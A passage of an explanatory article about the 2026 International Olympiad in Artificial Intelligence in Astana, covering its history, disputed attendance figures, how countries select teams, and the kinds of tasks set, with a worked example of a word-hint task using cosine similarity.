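# The Third International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, Astana 2026

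## What the AI olympiad is and who came to Astana

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) is a yearly contest in which secondary-school students build and train machine-learning models, which are programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The third edition ran in Astana, the capital of Kazakhstan, from 2 to 8 August 2026, under the patronage of UNESCO. The organisers had moved it there from Abu Dhabi. The final list of participants included more than a hundred countries and territories, and Russia won the most gold medals.

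### An olympiad for programs that learn

International science olympiads are annual subject contests for school students. The host country changes each year, and each participating country selects a small team to send. *Singapore Students Win 13 Gold Medals, 13 Silver Medals, 8 Bronze Medals* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Education, covers the summer's results from seven of them, including the mathematics olympiad, now in its 67th edition, and the artificial intelligence olympiad, in its third. Students travel as national teams but mostly compete individually, and medals are common by design. At the 2026 informatics olympiad, 187 of the 375 contestants won one, according to statistics from the International Olympiad in Informatics.

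The AI olympiad is easy to confuse with its closest relative, the informatics olympiad, because teenagers write code in both. IOI 2025's *About IOI* describes the informatics olympiad as an algorithmic competition. An algorithm is an exact set of steps for solving a problem. For instance, a contestant might have to write a program that finds the shortest route between any two towns on a road map with distances. There is an algorithm that always gives the right answer, and a good student can prove that it does. The hard part is finding one that is also fast enough on a very large map.

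Learning from examples offers no such proof. One of the six problems set in Beijing in 2025, which IOAI has published with reference solutions, was called Chicken Counting. A simplified version with invented numbers can introduce most of the vocabulary.

Suppose the organisers hand out 2,000 farmyard photographs, each labelled with the number of chickens in it. The photographs and their labels are the *training data*. Nobody can write rules for counting chickens from a grid of coloured dots, so the contestant sets up a *model*, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that takes a photograph and returns a count. At first the counts are nonsense. Training means running a few photographs through the model, measuring how far its counts are from the right ones, changing each adjustable number slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this thousands of times.

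The organisers keep back another 500 photographs, with their answers, as *hidden test data*. If the trained model gives the right count for 400 of them, its *accuracy* is 80%. The answers are hidden because a model can do well on its training data by memorising it. A program that stored all 2,000 training answers would score 100% on those photographs but would have no answer for a new one.

A contestant who trained a model from scratch, with only 2,000 photographs and a few hours, would probably do badly. The usual solution is *fine-tuning*, which means taking a model that someone else has trained on millions of general photographs, and that can already pick out edges, feathers and animals, and training it briefly on photographs of chickens. Even fine-tuning takes a lot of arithmetic, so contestants use a *GPU* (graphics processing unit), a chip that does thousands of simple calculations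 at once.

Chicken Counting belongs to *computer vision*, the branch of AI that deals with images. Other tasks deal with text and often involve adapting a *language model*, the kind of model that ChatGPT runs on. A language model has been trained on a huge body of writing to predict the next word, which enables it to answer questions or translate.

In informatics, a correct and fast program earns full marks, but in the chicken-counting task 80% loses to 83%, and nobody knows beforehand how high a score is possible. Contestants have to decide which model to start from, which errors to try to fix and when to stop, usually on incomplete evidence. They still need theory, and Singapore's ministry describes the individual contest as a test of both the concepts behind AI and the skill to put its methods into code.

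### From Burgas to Beijing

The idea came from Bulgaria. Elena Marinova, Lora Dineva, Rositsa Dekova, Aleksandar Velinov and Iva Gumnishka founded the olympiad through the LERAI Foundation, and Marinova chairs its board. Bulgaria's president and education ministry backed them. According to IOAI's *2025 Press release #1* (2025), experts at MIT, Oxford, Copenhagen and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi also helped them.

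The first edition, held in the Black Sea city of Burgas in August 2024, brought together 41 teams from 32 countries and territories. *Astana Hosts Largest International AI Olympiad to Date* (Pokidaev, 2026), like many other accounts, puts the number of students at nearly 200. That seems too high, because 41 teams would have at most 164 students under the limit of four per team used in later editions. A total of about 150 would also fit better with IOAI (2025), an account of the American team's medals, which says the number of contestants doubled between Burgas and Beijing to a little over 300.

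The olympiad took roughly its present form in Beijing in August 2025. The organisers held an individual contest alongside the team contest for the first time, and the team contest now involved robots. In Burgas, teams had used AI tools to make a cover and a video for a Bulgarian pop song.

Sources give two sets of attendance figures for Beijing. Shortly before the event, IOAI expected 310 students in 80 teams from 63 countries and territories. On the opening day, IOAI's *2025 Press release #2* (2025) counted 77 teams from 61, and IOAI's *2025 Press release #3* (2025) repeated those numbers at the close. NTU Singapore's *NTU-trained high schoolers win big at International Olympiad in AI* (2025) gives a field of 284 students, and Armradio's *Armenian student wins bronze at International AI Olympiad in Beijing* gives 284 from 60 countries. The figures of 310 students and 63 countries look like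 registrations, and those of 284 and 61 like actual attendance. The 284 may instead leave out contestants in the separate contest for newer countries, but then one would expect the number of countries to fall by more than one.

Recruitment then sped up. By 30 June 2026 IOAI had accredited organisers in 131 countries and territories, entitling them to send a team. IOAI's *Community Meeting* (2026), the slides for that day's meeting of national organisers, presents this as 68% of the 193 UN member states. The true share is lower, because several places on the olympiad's lists, including Hong Kong, Puerto Rico and the Isle of Man, are not member states. Financial assistance also helped. IOAI promised it to 40 delegations for Astana, more than twice as many as the year before.

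### The contests and the week

IOAI's *Contest Rules* for 2026 cover three contests for students. In the Individual Contest, each student works alone for six hours on each of two days, and the combined score decides the medals. In the Team Challenge, which has its own awards, national teams program robots, first in simulation and then, for the top ten teams, on real ones. GAITE (Global AI Talent Empowerment) is a simpler contest with hints, for countries with little olympiad history. The AI Models Track was new in 2026. Laboratories and companies entered AI systems that attempted the same type of problem remotely, without human help beyond starting or restarting them.

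The main host was the Competitive Programming Federation of Kazakhstan, and most of the week took place at the Kazakh National University of Sports. The timetable below follows *Republic of Kazakhstan*, IOAI's official page for the event.

| Date | Contests | Other events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 August | | Teams arrive |
| 3 August | Compulsory practice session, 07:00–09:00; Team Challenge, simulation round, 15:00–20:00 | Opening ceremony, 12:00 |
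| 4 August | First contest day, 09:00–15:00 | Announcement of the ten robotics finalists |
| 5 August | | Visit to Alem.ai, Astana's new AI centre; UNESCO lecture; sport |
| 6 August | Second contest day, 09:00–15:00 | Comic convention |
| 7 August | Team Challenge, final on robots at Alem.ai, 09:00–12:00 | Closing and awards ceremony, 16:00 |
| 8 August | | Teams leave |

An earlier version, IOAI's *Schedule*, puts the Individual Contest and GAITE in the same hall at the same hours on 4 and 6 August, so each student took only one of them. Team leaders began translating the tasks at five in the morning and stayed in quarantine until half past nine, half an hour after their students had started.

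### How many came

Sources on Astana disagree about the number of countries and, more seriously, about the number of students.

Reports give different numbers of countries because the official list changed over time. IOAI (2026) listed 95 countries by 20 May. When registration formally closed there were 103, with more than 120 teams. The slides of 30 June name 106, the figure used in press coverage of the opening. Denmark, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates were later added and Mauritius was removed, bringing the total to 108, which most accounts written after the event use. Some reports kept an older figure. On 15 August, Polskie Radio's *Polish students excel at the international AI Olympics* (2026) still placed Poland third out of 103.

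The largest figure for the number of students, more than 500, is the least credible. Pokidaev and the city government's *Astana Hosts IOAI 2026* (Astana.kz, 2026) both report that many at the opening. But a country may enter at most two teams of four. JetBrains' *Cyprus IOAI Team Training*, a recruitment page for the Cypriot team, gives the number of teams as 118, or at most 472 students. More than 500 students would have required at least 126 full teams.

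The figure of 500 probably began as an estimate of everyone attending. The local news site DKNews.kz ran the headline *500 Young AI Talents from 103 Countries Gather in Astana* (2026), but Safin's *IOAI 2026*, published later on the same site, gave around 500 as the total for participants, mentors and jury members together. That total is probably too low. Poland brought four adults with its eight students, and even one adult for each of the 108 delegations would take the total well past 550.

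Reports from returning delegations are more precise and nearly agree. AlphaGalileo's *Philippines bags silver, bronze medals in int’l AI Olympiad debut* gives 466 competitors, Ziniu News' *历史突破！南外学子获国际人工智能奥林匹克竞赛金牌* (2026) gives 471, and *A Proud Achievement At The 3rd International Olympiad In Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Türkiye's state research council, TÜBİTAK, gives 473. All three give 108 countries. None explains how it counted, but a few late withdrawals could explain the difference of seven, if 473 people registered and 466 remained at the end.

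That leaves a rival set of figures, which is harder to dismiss. Singapore's ministry, whose country hosts the next edition, gave 440 participants from 95 countries in September, and JetBrains has the same two numbers along with its 118 teams. There are at least three ways to read them:

- They could be out of date. The 95 matches the May registration count exactly, and the ministry may have copied an old summary.
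- They could leave out GAITE. The gap would then be 13 countries and about 30 students, which is plausible for small beginners' delegations. In June, however, IOAI had accredited only seven countries for GAITE, so at least six more would have had to switch to it.
- They could count the students who actually turned up. Beijing lost about 8% of its expected students between registration and contest, and a fall from 473 to 440 would be 7%.

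The exact match supports the first reading. The precedent supports the third, as does the ministry's accuracy about contestants at the informatics olympiad. Its figure of 375 there matches the official one, although it counts 97 countries and the organisers count 92. There is no published attendance record to settle which reading is right. The final lists for Astana have about 470 students from 108 countries and territories, and at least 440 of them probably competed.

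The field grew by more than half on any of these counts. Pokidaev's estimate that it was more than 60% larger than Beijing's seems to be based on 500 students against 310, both of which are high figures. Comparing 466 with 284 gives 64%, and the most cautious comparison, 440 with 284, gives 55%. In its third year, the AI olympiad overtook the informatics olympiad, whose 38th edition drew 375 contestants to Tashkent a week later. It was still much smaller than the mathematics olympiad, which had 666 contestants from 117 countries and territories.

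## How countries choose and train their teams

Every student in Astana had first been selected at home, and selection methods vary widely between countries. Brazil's selection reportedly began with 965,000 entrants, while the Isle of Man picks its team from the best students in its linguistics olympiad. IOAI sets a few conditions on age, schooling and openness, and leaves the rest to the organisation it has accredited in each country, which may be a ministry, a university, a teachers' association or a company.

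### Who may compete

According to IOAI's *Registration* page, contestants had to be 20 or younger on 1 July 2026 and still in full-time primary or secondary education on or after 1 December 2025. The December date lets in students who leave school in the spring, and final-year students are common on national teams. Home-schooled students qualified if they were still working towards a school diploma on that date. The age limit was about a year lower for the 2025 olympiad in Beijing, where contestants had to be under 20 on the first day, according to that year's *Registration* page.

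A country may send up to two teams of four students, each with an adult leader, and pays more for the second team. Countries that registered by the end of January paid €1,550 for the first team and €3,000 for the second, while those that registered in May paid €2,600 and €3,700. The total for eight students was therefore between €4,550 and €6,300, which covered their rooms and meals for the week but not flights, visas or insurance. From February, a country could register a second team only if places were left.

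IOAI expects countries to choose contestants by their results in country-wide competitions in AI, informatics, mathematics, linguistics or a related field. The accredited organisation has to run these competitions and open them to all residents who go to school in the country. In 2025 the coordinators could use any fair method. Countries in GAITE, the contest for newcomers, may still select less rigorously.

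### From registration to the team: Russia

Russia's route to the olympiad is one of the longest and takes up most of a school year. A student hoping to compete in Astana would have registered for the Russian Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence in the autumn of 2025. The education ministry (Минпросвещения России, 2024) has organised it every autumn since 2021 under a federal AI project, for pupils in grades 8 to 11. By 2025 it also accepted students from abroad (HSE University, *Registration for Russian Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence 2025 Now Open*).

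A student could start with a training round to practise on earlier problems. The organisers counted 72,316 registrations for it that season and 52,260 for the qualifying round that followed. Many students presumably registered for both, so adding the two numbers would count them twice.

The qualifying round is online and tests mathematics, programming and machine learning. A year later it had six tasks, according to *Школьники и студенты могут присоединиться к олимпиаде по ИИ до 6 октября* (2026), an article in the Russian teachers' newspaper Учительская газета. The tasks included writing code, building a model that made accurate predictions and answering ten questions about a table of data.

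An open online round is easy to cheat in. In the 2025 qualifier, the organisers disqualified 977 students after plagiarism checks. That is 1.9% of registrations, but the share among students who submitted work must be higher, since some who register never submit anything. Plagiarism checks are also better at catching copied answers than new ones written by a friend or a chatbot. Later rounds held in person are harder and also help prevent cheating.

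The field shrinks fast after the qualifier. The 2026 season, whose winners are candidates for the 2027 team, shows how fast:

- More than 68,000 people applied, and 3,540 from 29 countries reached the main round, according to Учительская газета's *Космические задачи и 100 баллов ЕГЭ* (2026). The largest group of school applicants, almost 18,000, was in ninth grade.
- Sixty reached the final and 11 won medals, as Vesti.ru's *Чернышенко: почти 70 тыс человек стали участниками Всероссийской олимпиады по ИИ* (2026) reported from the awards ceremony.

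Few of these applicants could realistically have hoped to reach the international olympiad, but winners and runners-up of the national olympiad get extra points for university admission or skip the entrance exams, according to www1.ru's *Winners of the All-Russian Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence will have a chance* (2024).

Doing well in the autumn does not put a student on the national team. Central University and the AI Alliance then take over from the ministry. Central University is Russia's accredited organisation and, according to HSE University, was set up with support from T-Bank. The AI Alliance is an association of companies that includes T-Bank, Sber and VKontakte. Ahead of Beijing, the two organisations started an online course for olympiad finalists, according to www1.ru's *Russian schoolchildren will begin preparing for the International AI Olympiad* (2024). Winners of the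 AI Challenge, a contest with a prize fund of 15.6 million roubles, can also join the national team's training programme, according to the AI Alliance.

The deciding round was the Northern Eurasia Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (NEOAI), held in May 2026. According to Central University's *Northern Eurasia Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence 2026*, contestants work alone, Russians compete on site, and students from other countries normally take part online. AI Alliance's *The Russian National Team for the International AI Olympiad (IOAI 2026)* (2026) reports that the preliminary rounds had 164 candidates from 17 countries, and that 60 students from 23 Russian cities came to the campus of SberUniversity, Sberbank's corporate university. They worked on 12 problems, spent more than 30 hours in competition rounds and heard 13 lectures, mostly from people at the companies. The Alliance also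 mentions 140 hours of continuous work, but this is probably the length of the whole camp, since 140 hours of work in seven days would leave only four hours a night for sleep.

The eight students chosen there trained for another two months. Their head coach, Alexander Gushchin of Central University, is a grandmaster on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Other trainers came from Huawei's Moscow office, Sber's devices division and several universities. AI Alliance's *For the third consecutive year, the Russian high school team* (2026) lists the contestants' schools:

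| Place | School | Contestants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| St Petersburg | Presidential Physics and Mathematics Lyceum No. 239 | 1 |
| St Petersburg | Secondary School No. 667 | 1 |
| Novosibirsk | Lyceum No. 22 "Hope of Siberia" | 2 |
| Sirius, near Sochi | Presidential Lyceum "Sirius" | 1 |
| Moscow | Letovo School | 1 |
| Volgograd | Lyceum No. 8 | 1 |
| Izhevsk | School of the Center for Mathematical and Natural Sciences | 1 |

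Six of the eight students were in eleventh grade, the last year of Russian school, and only one went to school in Moscow. Most of their schools are lyceums or specialise in mathematics and science, so these students had probably gone through selective admission long before they entered the AI olympiad.

The state backs the mass competition in the autumn, and the companies seem to pay for much of the camp and the training. Sberbank's first deputy chairman heads the Alliance's supervisory board. The Alliance's chief executive, Valeria Vorobyova, described the aim as a predictable supply of specialists whom businesses can rely on.

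### Vietnam and Romania

Vietnam's selection is much smaller, and its organiser has changed. In 2024 an apparently private body, the Research Institute of Creative Education (RICE), ran it on behalf of the international organisers, according to RICE's *Vòng Quốc gia Kỳ thi Olympic Trí tuệ nhân tạo Quốc tế*. The education ministry now runs it, and in 2026 held two rounds for the first time, aiming to select eight students. Happy Vietnam's *Vietnam wins seven medals at 3rd International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 1,188 students sat an online test and 246 of them went on to an in-person AI programming test.

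Happy Vietnam reports that the 1,188 entrants came from 34 provinces and cities, which is all of them since the mergers of 2025. The technology company FPT counts 32 participating institutions, of which 28 are provincial education departments and four are universities. FPT's breakdown is more specific and suggests that a few provinces entered nobody. The universities presumably entered pupils from the selective high schools that some of them run.

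The ministry stayed in charge of the contest, but FPT supplied the examination platform and GPUs, so it had firsthand knowledge of the event. A practical AI exam for 246 people needs far more computing power than a written one. Selective schools matter in Vietnam too. Bronze medallist Nguyen Le Duy Khang, a tenth-grader, attends Le Hong Phong High School for the Gifted in Ho Chi Minh City (Tuoi Tre News, 2026).

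Romania has only recently introduced a dedicated contest to select its team. IOAI's official list, *Countries & territories*, gives the Romanian Computer Science Teachers Association as the accredited organisation and says the team is drawn from prizewinners in mathematics, informatics, linguistics and two technology contests. This entry is probably out of date, because in April 2026 HRIA (2026), an AI hub at Bucharest's Politehnica university, described a national AI olympiad with county, national and team-selection stages, whose winners would go to the IOAI. The education ministry and the leading technical universities support the olympiad.

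The syllabus, *Programa pentru Olimpiada Academică de Inteligență Artificială* (2025), is part of regulations that start in the 2025–26 school year. It adds a local stage below the county one, with modest material. Students need to program in Python, load text files, tables and images, fill in missing values, and put numbers on a common scale so that a model can compare them. They also need some older AI methods, such as searching step by step through possible solutions to a puzzle. A good student could learn all this in a few months without owning a GPU.

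### Other ways to pick a team

The table compares these systems with several others. The figures come from different seasons, and some organisers counted registrations while others counted students who sat the test.

| Country or territory | Season | First round | Later rounds | Students chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil | 2026 | Reportedly 965,000 entrants | Further phases, the last one combining training and tests | 4 |
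| Russia | 2025–26 | 52,260 registrations for the qualifier | 60 at the selection camp | 8 |
| Vietnam | 2026 | 1,188 students | 246 in the programming test | 8 |
| Hong Kong | 2026 | More than 800 students | 25 finalists, then 12 in training | 8 |
| China | 2025 | National qualifying round | More than 160 finalists | 8 |
| Japan | 2026 | Ten-day data contest | Reports and interviews, then 8 at the regional olympiad | 4 |

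The Chinese figure is for the team that competed in Beijing, not Astana.

Japan puts the most effort into assessing each candidate. In its opening contest, students have ten days to build the best model they can for a set of data. This is closer to real work than a three-hour exam, but it also leaves plenty of time to get help. The top 10% write reports on their solutions, and each candidate later has a 30-minute technical interview. Students would struggle to explain a model for half an hour if somebody else had built it, so the interviews probably catch cheating that a plagiarism check would miss.

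Singapore's selection starts with 300 multiple-choice questions in three hours, or 36 seconds each. The top 150 students go on to theory questions and Python programming. In June 2026 ten students spent a week at a residential camp at Nanyang Technological University, described in NTU's *Preparing Singapore's IOAI Team* (2026). The camp was meant to move them from textbook exercises to open-ended problems, where they had to read technical papers, compare methods and repair failing models under time pressure.

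Ukraine's opening round is easier still. A+ Education Holding's *National AI Olympiad* describes a free online quiz on basic digital and media literacy, which students could take at any time over about six weeks. More than 2,200 people took part in the season, according to A+ Education Holding's *Ukraine's National Team for the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence 2026*. Poland holds a supervised contest in four university cities as early as the second round. The University of Wrocław expected 29 contestants at its site in March, according to its *3rd Artificial Intelligence Olympiad*.

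Many countries have no separate AI olympiad. Bulgaria chooses from the top students in its selections for the mathematics, informatics and linguistics olympiads, and Malaysia does much the same. Egypt and Serbia rely on informatics alone. This saves the expense of a separate contest and finds students who can program and reason, but they still need to be taught machine learning before August.

Moldova has tried a different kind of contest, in which teams spend months on a project with mentors and then present it to a jury (Moldova Live, *Moldova is organizing, for the first time, the National Artificial Intelligence Olympiad*). A good project takes planning, teamwork and a persuasive presentation. The IOAI's medals depend on individual work, so the winners of such a contest may not be the students who would score best at the IOAI.

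### Regional olympiads

A growing number of regional contests fall between the national ones and the IOAI. The African olympiad took place in Sousse, Tunisia, on 9–12 April 2026, with some contestants online. China hosted the Asia-Pacific olympiad (APOAI) on 13–20 June, also partly online. Participants from 18 countries worked on four problems for a total of six hours. Olympiads for Europe and the Americas are due to follow in 2027.

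According to the AI Alliance, countries may use a regional olympiad as an official qualifier for the IOAI but do not have to. Japan sends eight students to the APOAI and picks four of them for the IOAI, and it is the only country that makes both a national and a regional stage compulsory. In 2026 it had about six weeks between the APOAI and the IOAI in Astana. For most other countries, a regional olympiad is mainly practice against foreign competitors.

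Two contests with regional names are national selections that outsiders can enter. One is Russia's NEOAI. IOAI's *Northern Eurasian Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (NEOAI) 2026* (2026) recommended it to other countries for practice and invited their coaches to help write the problems. It is still small but has grown since 2025, when it had eight problems and 89 participants, according to IOAI's *Northern Eurasia OAI 2025* (2025). The other is the USA–North America AI Olympiad, which is open to students in the United States and Canada. Nearly 200 of them reached its second round, at Harvard and MIT in April 2026, and a camp at Harvard in June determined who made the American team.

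Russia will host the next APOAI in April 2027, organised by Central University and the AI Alliance. The Alliance says it will be the first edition held on a host country's territory, after earlier ones online, but this is hard to reconcile with the 2026 edition in China. The move to April makes sense because the 2027 IOAI starts on 4 July, almost a month earlier than the one in Astana did.

### Paid bootcamps and free preparation

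Few schools teach the skills that selection depends on, so courses have appeared for families who want their children to learn them. IOAI has published a statement saying that it does not organise or charge for bootcamps, training camps or workshops outside the official programme, and that neither attending nor skipping one has "any bearing" on a student's eligibility, selection or participation.

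The statement rules out buying a place, though a good paid course might well raise a student's score in a national qualifier. It does not apply to camps like those in Russia and Singapore, which are part of the national team's own preparation. Students without money for a course can use the past tasks that IOAI publishes. Central University links to these, to problems from several countries' qualifiers, and to a course for school students.

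Getting a team to the olympiad can be harder than training it. In the Philippines, a research laboratory at Ateneo de Manila University runs the selection on a non-profit basis. *Open to all PHL schools*, in Boracay Island News, carried the laboratory's appeal for partners to help with travel and registration costs when the olympiad was still planned for Abu Dhabi.

### Do more entrants bring more medals?

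The results from Astana offer little evidence that countries which search among more students find better ones, though national organisers like to announce large numbers of entrants.

Brazil's olympiad had more than 716,000 registrations in 2025 and reportedly 965,000 in 2026, but its rules provide for a team of four, so Brazil could win at most four medals. Vietnam tested 1,188 students and won seven medals, as DTiNews' *Vietnam wins seven medals at International AI Olympiad* (2026) reported. Cyprus, whose population is about as large as the number of registrations in Brazil, won four bronzes and two honourable mentions with a team selected by the software company JetBrains.

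Comparing totals is a little unfair to Brazil, since Vietnam sent twice as many students. Russia's results are easier to compare from year to year because its team size stayed the same. About 18,000 schoolchildren took part in its national olympiad in 2024, and the team that followed won six golds, a silver and a bronze in Beijing, according to HSE University. A year later there were 52,260 registrations for the qualifier, and the next team won seven golds and a bronze. Not everyone who registers takes part, so the real growth was probably smaller than these figures imply. The much larger entry coincided with one more gold, though a team that already wins eight medals has little room to improve.

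A campaign that brings hundreds of thousands more entrants to an AI contest does little for this summer's team, because entrants are far from a random sample. The first thousand to sign up probably include most of the teenagers who already program seriously, so the campaign will mostly reach beginners. If entrants were a random sample and talent followed a bell curve, the larger numbers would be a big advantage: the best of a thousand would typically stand about 3.2 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9. Such a campaign is still worth running, because some of the beginners may be very good in three years' time.

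Romania's results suggest that many of the medals go to students who trained for older olympiads. All eight of its students won medals in Astana, three of them gold, according to Bursa's *Romanian students win gold at the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The regulations for Romania's AI olympiad had been in force for less than a year. One season is too short to turn beginners into gold medallists, so most of these students had probably learned programming and mathematics for the older olympiads, from which Romania used to pick its team.

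## What the contestants had to solve

IOAI publishes three practice tasks in July, which gives students who have never trained a model about a month to catch up. The first contest day extends those tasks, and the second has new ones. According to IOAI (2026), each day in Astana had three tasks, which it also planned to use in its track for AI systems.

### Practice at home, then two days in the hall

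Sources differ on how long the 2026 at-home round lasted. Pokidaev gives it a month, and so does IOAI's *Call For Tasks*, which invites researchers to write problems for the 2027 olympiad. The slides that IOAI showed national organisers in June give the dates as 1 to 15 July. Both may be right, since the round opened 34 days before the first contest day and the platform probably accepted solutions only during the fortnight. The International Scientific Committee, which prepares the tasks, planned to meet on 20 July, and a meeting with the national organisers to go through results and appeals was scheduled for two days later.

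At-home scores do not count towards medals, so students can try ideas that might fail. They can read papers, ask a coach and spend a week learning something that would take too long to learn in an afternoon. For the 2025 round, IOAI (2025) asked contestants to work individually and gave each team an account with GPU time, which must have helped students without a powerful computer of their own. The round also lets teams get used to the submission platform, as IOAI pointed out when it launched the 2026 edition.

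The practice tasks return on the first contest day, changed enough that a memorised solution is nearly useless. The table lists three tasks from Burgas in 2024, which had only one contest day, and one from the task list that IOAI published after Beijing.

| Edition and type | Practised at home | Set in the hall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024, structured data | Create the best inputs for a fixed model | The same idea with new data, a new model and a different kind of answer |
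| 2024, text | Fine-tune a language model on enciphered text | Extend a similar classifier to two more categories |
| 2024, images | Make an image generator draw a zebra when asked for a giraffe, and the reverse | Make it add a fire hydrant when asked for a cow |
| 2025, images | Satellite Weather Forecasting | Chicken Counting |

In the zebra task, students had to change the model's *weights*, the adjustable numbers inside it, and could not change the request typed into the generator. This kind of generator first turns each word of a request into a list of numbers, and those lists are part of the weights. One possible solution is to swap the lists for "zebra" and "giraffe", which takes a few lines of code. This does not help with the hydrant, because the cow has to stay in the picture. A student who had spent the month studying how the generator turns words into pictures would have had other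 methods to try.

The step from satellite weather to chickens looks bigger, and what carried over was presumably the general method of getting numbers out of pictures.

Preparation has also become more valuable because students now have much less time per task. In Burgas, the on-site stage lasted eight hours, according to IOAI, so a team of four sharing three problems had almost 11 person-hours per problem. In Beijing and Astana, every student worked alone on six tasks for 12 hours, or two hours per task. Loading the data, getting a first model to train and finding the bugs can easily take an hour, and a student who did something similar in July will be quicker. But students have to remember how they did it, because IOAI (2025) allowed no books, manuals or storage media in the hall.

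Contestants don't have this head start on the second day. In Beijing, the second day's tasks were Restroom Icon Matching, Antique Painting Authentication and Pixel Efficiency, which mostly involved images. This was bad luck for anyone who had specialised in language, but some such luck is unavoidable with only three tasks a day.

If all six tasks are worth the same number of points, as they were in 2025, half of the points come from themes the students have already practised. Well-coached teams benefit most from that, but two days of only unfamiliar themes would probably be worse for newcomers, who would have to prepare for all of machine learning without knowing where to begin.

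### The tasks of 2026

IOAI promised to publish the 2026 tasks and their data within six weeks of the contest, by about 19 September. Its call for 2027 tasks links to the collection for 2024 to 2026. Pokidaev's article, which appeared between the two contest days, describes two of the three at-home tasks but none of the six contest tasks. The first contest day, 4 August, developed themes from the at-home round, so those two tasks also give some idea of what students faced that day.

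In one problem, students trained a model to guide a delivery robot around obstacles to a package and then to the correct destination. The natural method for this is *reinforcement learning*, in which nobody supplies the right answers. The program generates its own data by trying out moves. It receives a reward when something goes well and gradually becomes more likely to choose the moves that led to rewards. The result is a rule for choosing the next move in any situation.

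The robot's best move depends on where the package is and where it has to go, as well as on the robot's own position. From the same square, the robot should head for the package if it hasn't picked it up yet, and for the destination if it has. In a hypothetical warehouse with 100 squares, four shelves where the package might be, and four possible destinations, the package is either on one of the four shelves or on the robot, so the model has to learn what to do in 100 × 5 × 4 = 2,000 situations.

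Rewards are also rare at first. A robot that moves at random hardly ever completes a delivery, so it has almost nothing to learn from. The student can add a small reward for picking up the package, but if the robot can put it down again, it may learn to keep picking the package up and dropping it, collecting the reward each time.

The other task was a version of Twenty Questions. The program had to identify a hidden animal from roughly 1,400 possibilities using at most 15 yes-or-no questions. A perfect question halves the list of remaining animals. Ten such questions can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 animals and eleven can distinguish 2,048, so eleven would always be enough.

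Real questions are rarely perfect, and information theory gives a way to tell how imperfect they can be. If a share *p* of the remaining animals would get the answer yes, the question yields on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits of information. An even split yields one bit. Singling out one animal from 1,400 takes log₂ 1,400 ≈ 10.45 bits, or about 0.70 bits from each of 15 questions, and a question that splits the list 19 to 81 yields about that much. So the program can afford fairly lopsided questions such as "Is it a bird?" What it cannot afford is "Is it a giant panda?", which at the start of the game yields less than 0.01 bits.

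Wrong answers may cause more trouble than lopsided questions. Suppose, for illustration, that each answer has a 95% chance of being correct. The chance of 15 correct answers in a row is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. A program that crosses animals off after every answer would lose the right one in more than half of the games that run to the full 15 questions. A safer program keeps a probability for every animal. An answer that counts against an animal lowers its probability without ruling it out, so later answers can raise it again.

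Both tasks ask for a series of decisions, each depending on what happened before, unlike the tasks from Burgas. The language task there asked students to adapt one model to enciphered text in an unknown language, so that students could not read it and the model could not rely on languages it had seen. If the cipher replaced each letter with a fixed other letter, the English word "the" might become "wkh", which a trained model would not recognize, but it would still be one of the most common words and still tend to come before nouns. With enough text, fine-tuning can teach the model these patterns again.

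Two practice tasks are weak evidence of a change of direction. IOAI told companies on its *AI Model Track* page that the 2026 problems would be similar in nature to those of 2025. The animal game closely resembles Beijing's Concepts, except that in Concepts the student's program gives the clues and a language model guesses.

### One task from start to finish

Concepts, the third problem of the first day in Beijing, shows how a contestant gets from the task statement to a good score. *IOAI 2025 Day 1* (2025), from an IOAI solution repository, has an abridged version of the task and unofficial notes on how several national teams solved it.

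The student receives a list of permitted hints, such as Box, Weapon, Society and Fire. The guesser, a language model on the judging server, chooses from another list of words, one of which is the target. The student submits a *notebook*, a document that combines code with its results, and the code must produce four sequences of up to ten hints. The guesser uses the hints to return its ten best guesses. The more confidently it finds the target, the better the score.

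Contestants could use their own language models to choose the hints, but only ones with fewer than a billion *parameters*, or adjustable numbers. Such models are tiny compared with commercial chatbots.

A sensible first step, before writing any code, is to check whether the possible target words on the lists are very different from one another or include groups of near-synonyms that a guesser would confuse. In 2025, when contestants found a task description unclear, the committee's standard reply was to look at the dataset and the baseline first.

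It also helps to work out what the metric rewards. Suppose, as an invented rule, that a sequence earns 1 if the guesser puts the target first, 0.9 if it puts it second, and so on down to 0.1 for tenth place, with nothing if the target is missing. The score is the average over the four sequences. A student whose sequences get the target into first, third and eighth place, and fail once, has

(1 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0) / 4 = 0.525.

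Moving the third-place sequence to first would raise the score to 0.575, while getting the failed sequence to fifth would raise it to 0.675. Under this rule, the student should fix failed sequences before improving those that already succeed.

The organisers provided a *baseline solution*, a simple working program that asked Facebook's OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, to write the hints. The obvious improvement was to explain the task better in the request, add a few examples, and switch to a somewhat larger model from the Qwen family. According to the IOAI solution repository, this was worth about 16 to 18 points out of 100. Even the best models of the permitted size were very bad at the task.

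A second weakness, which a bigger model might share, is overlooking the other words on the guesser's list. Asked for a hint about a volcano, a language model will probably offer Fire, but that may lead the guesser to "candle" if it is also on the list. A good hint has to fit the target better than it fits any other word on the list.

A solution credited to Greece, worth 67 points, was built on this comparison and mostly did without text generation. It turned every hint and every possible target into a *vector*, a list of numbers that a model assigns to a word in such a way that words with related meanings get similar lists. The program then measured how close two vectors *a* and *b* are by their *cosine similarity*,

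cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The program multiplies each number in one vector by the number in the same position in the other and adds up the results. It then divides this sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but the invented ones in this example have only two. Volcano is (4, 3), candle is (5, 0), castle is (0, 5), and the hint Fire is (24, 7). The similarity between Fire and volcano is (24 × 4 + 7 × 3) / (25 × 5) = 117/125, or about 0.94. The table adds three more invented hints, with volcano as the target.

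| Hint | Vector | Volcano | Candle | Castle | Use it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fire | (24, 7) | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.28 | No |
| Smoke | (12, 5) | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.38 | Yes |
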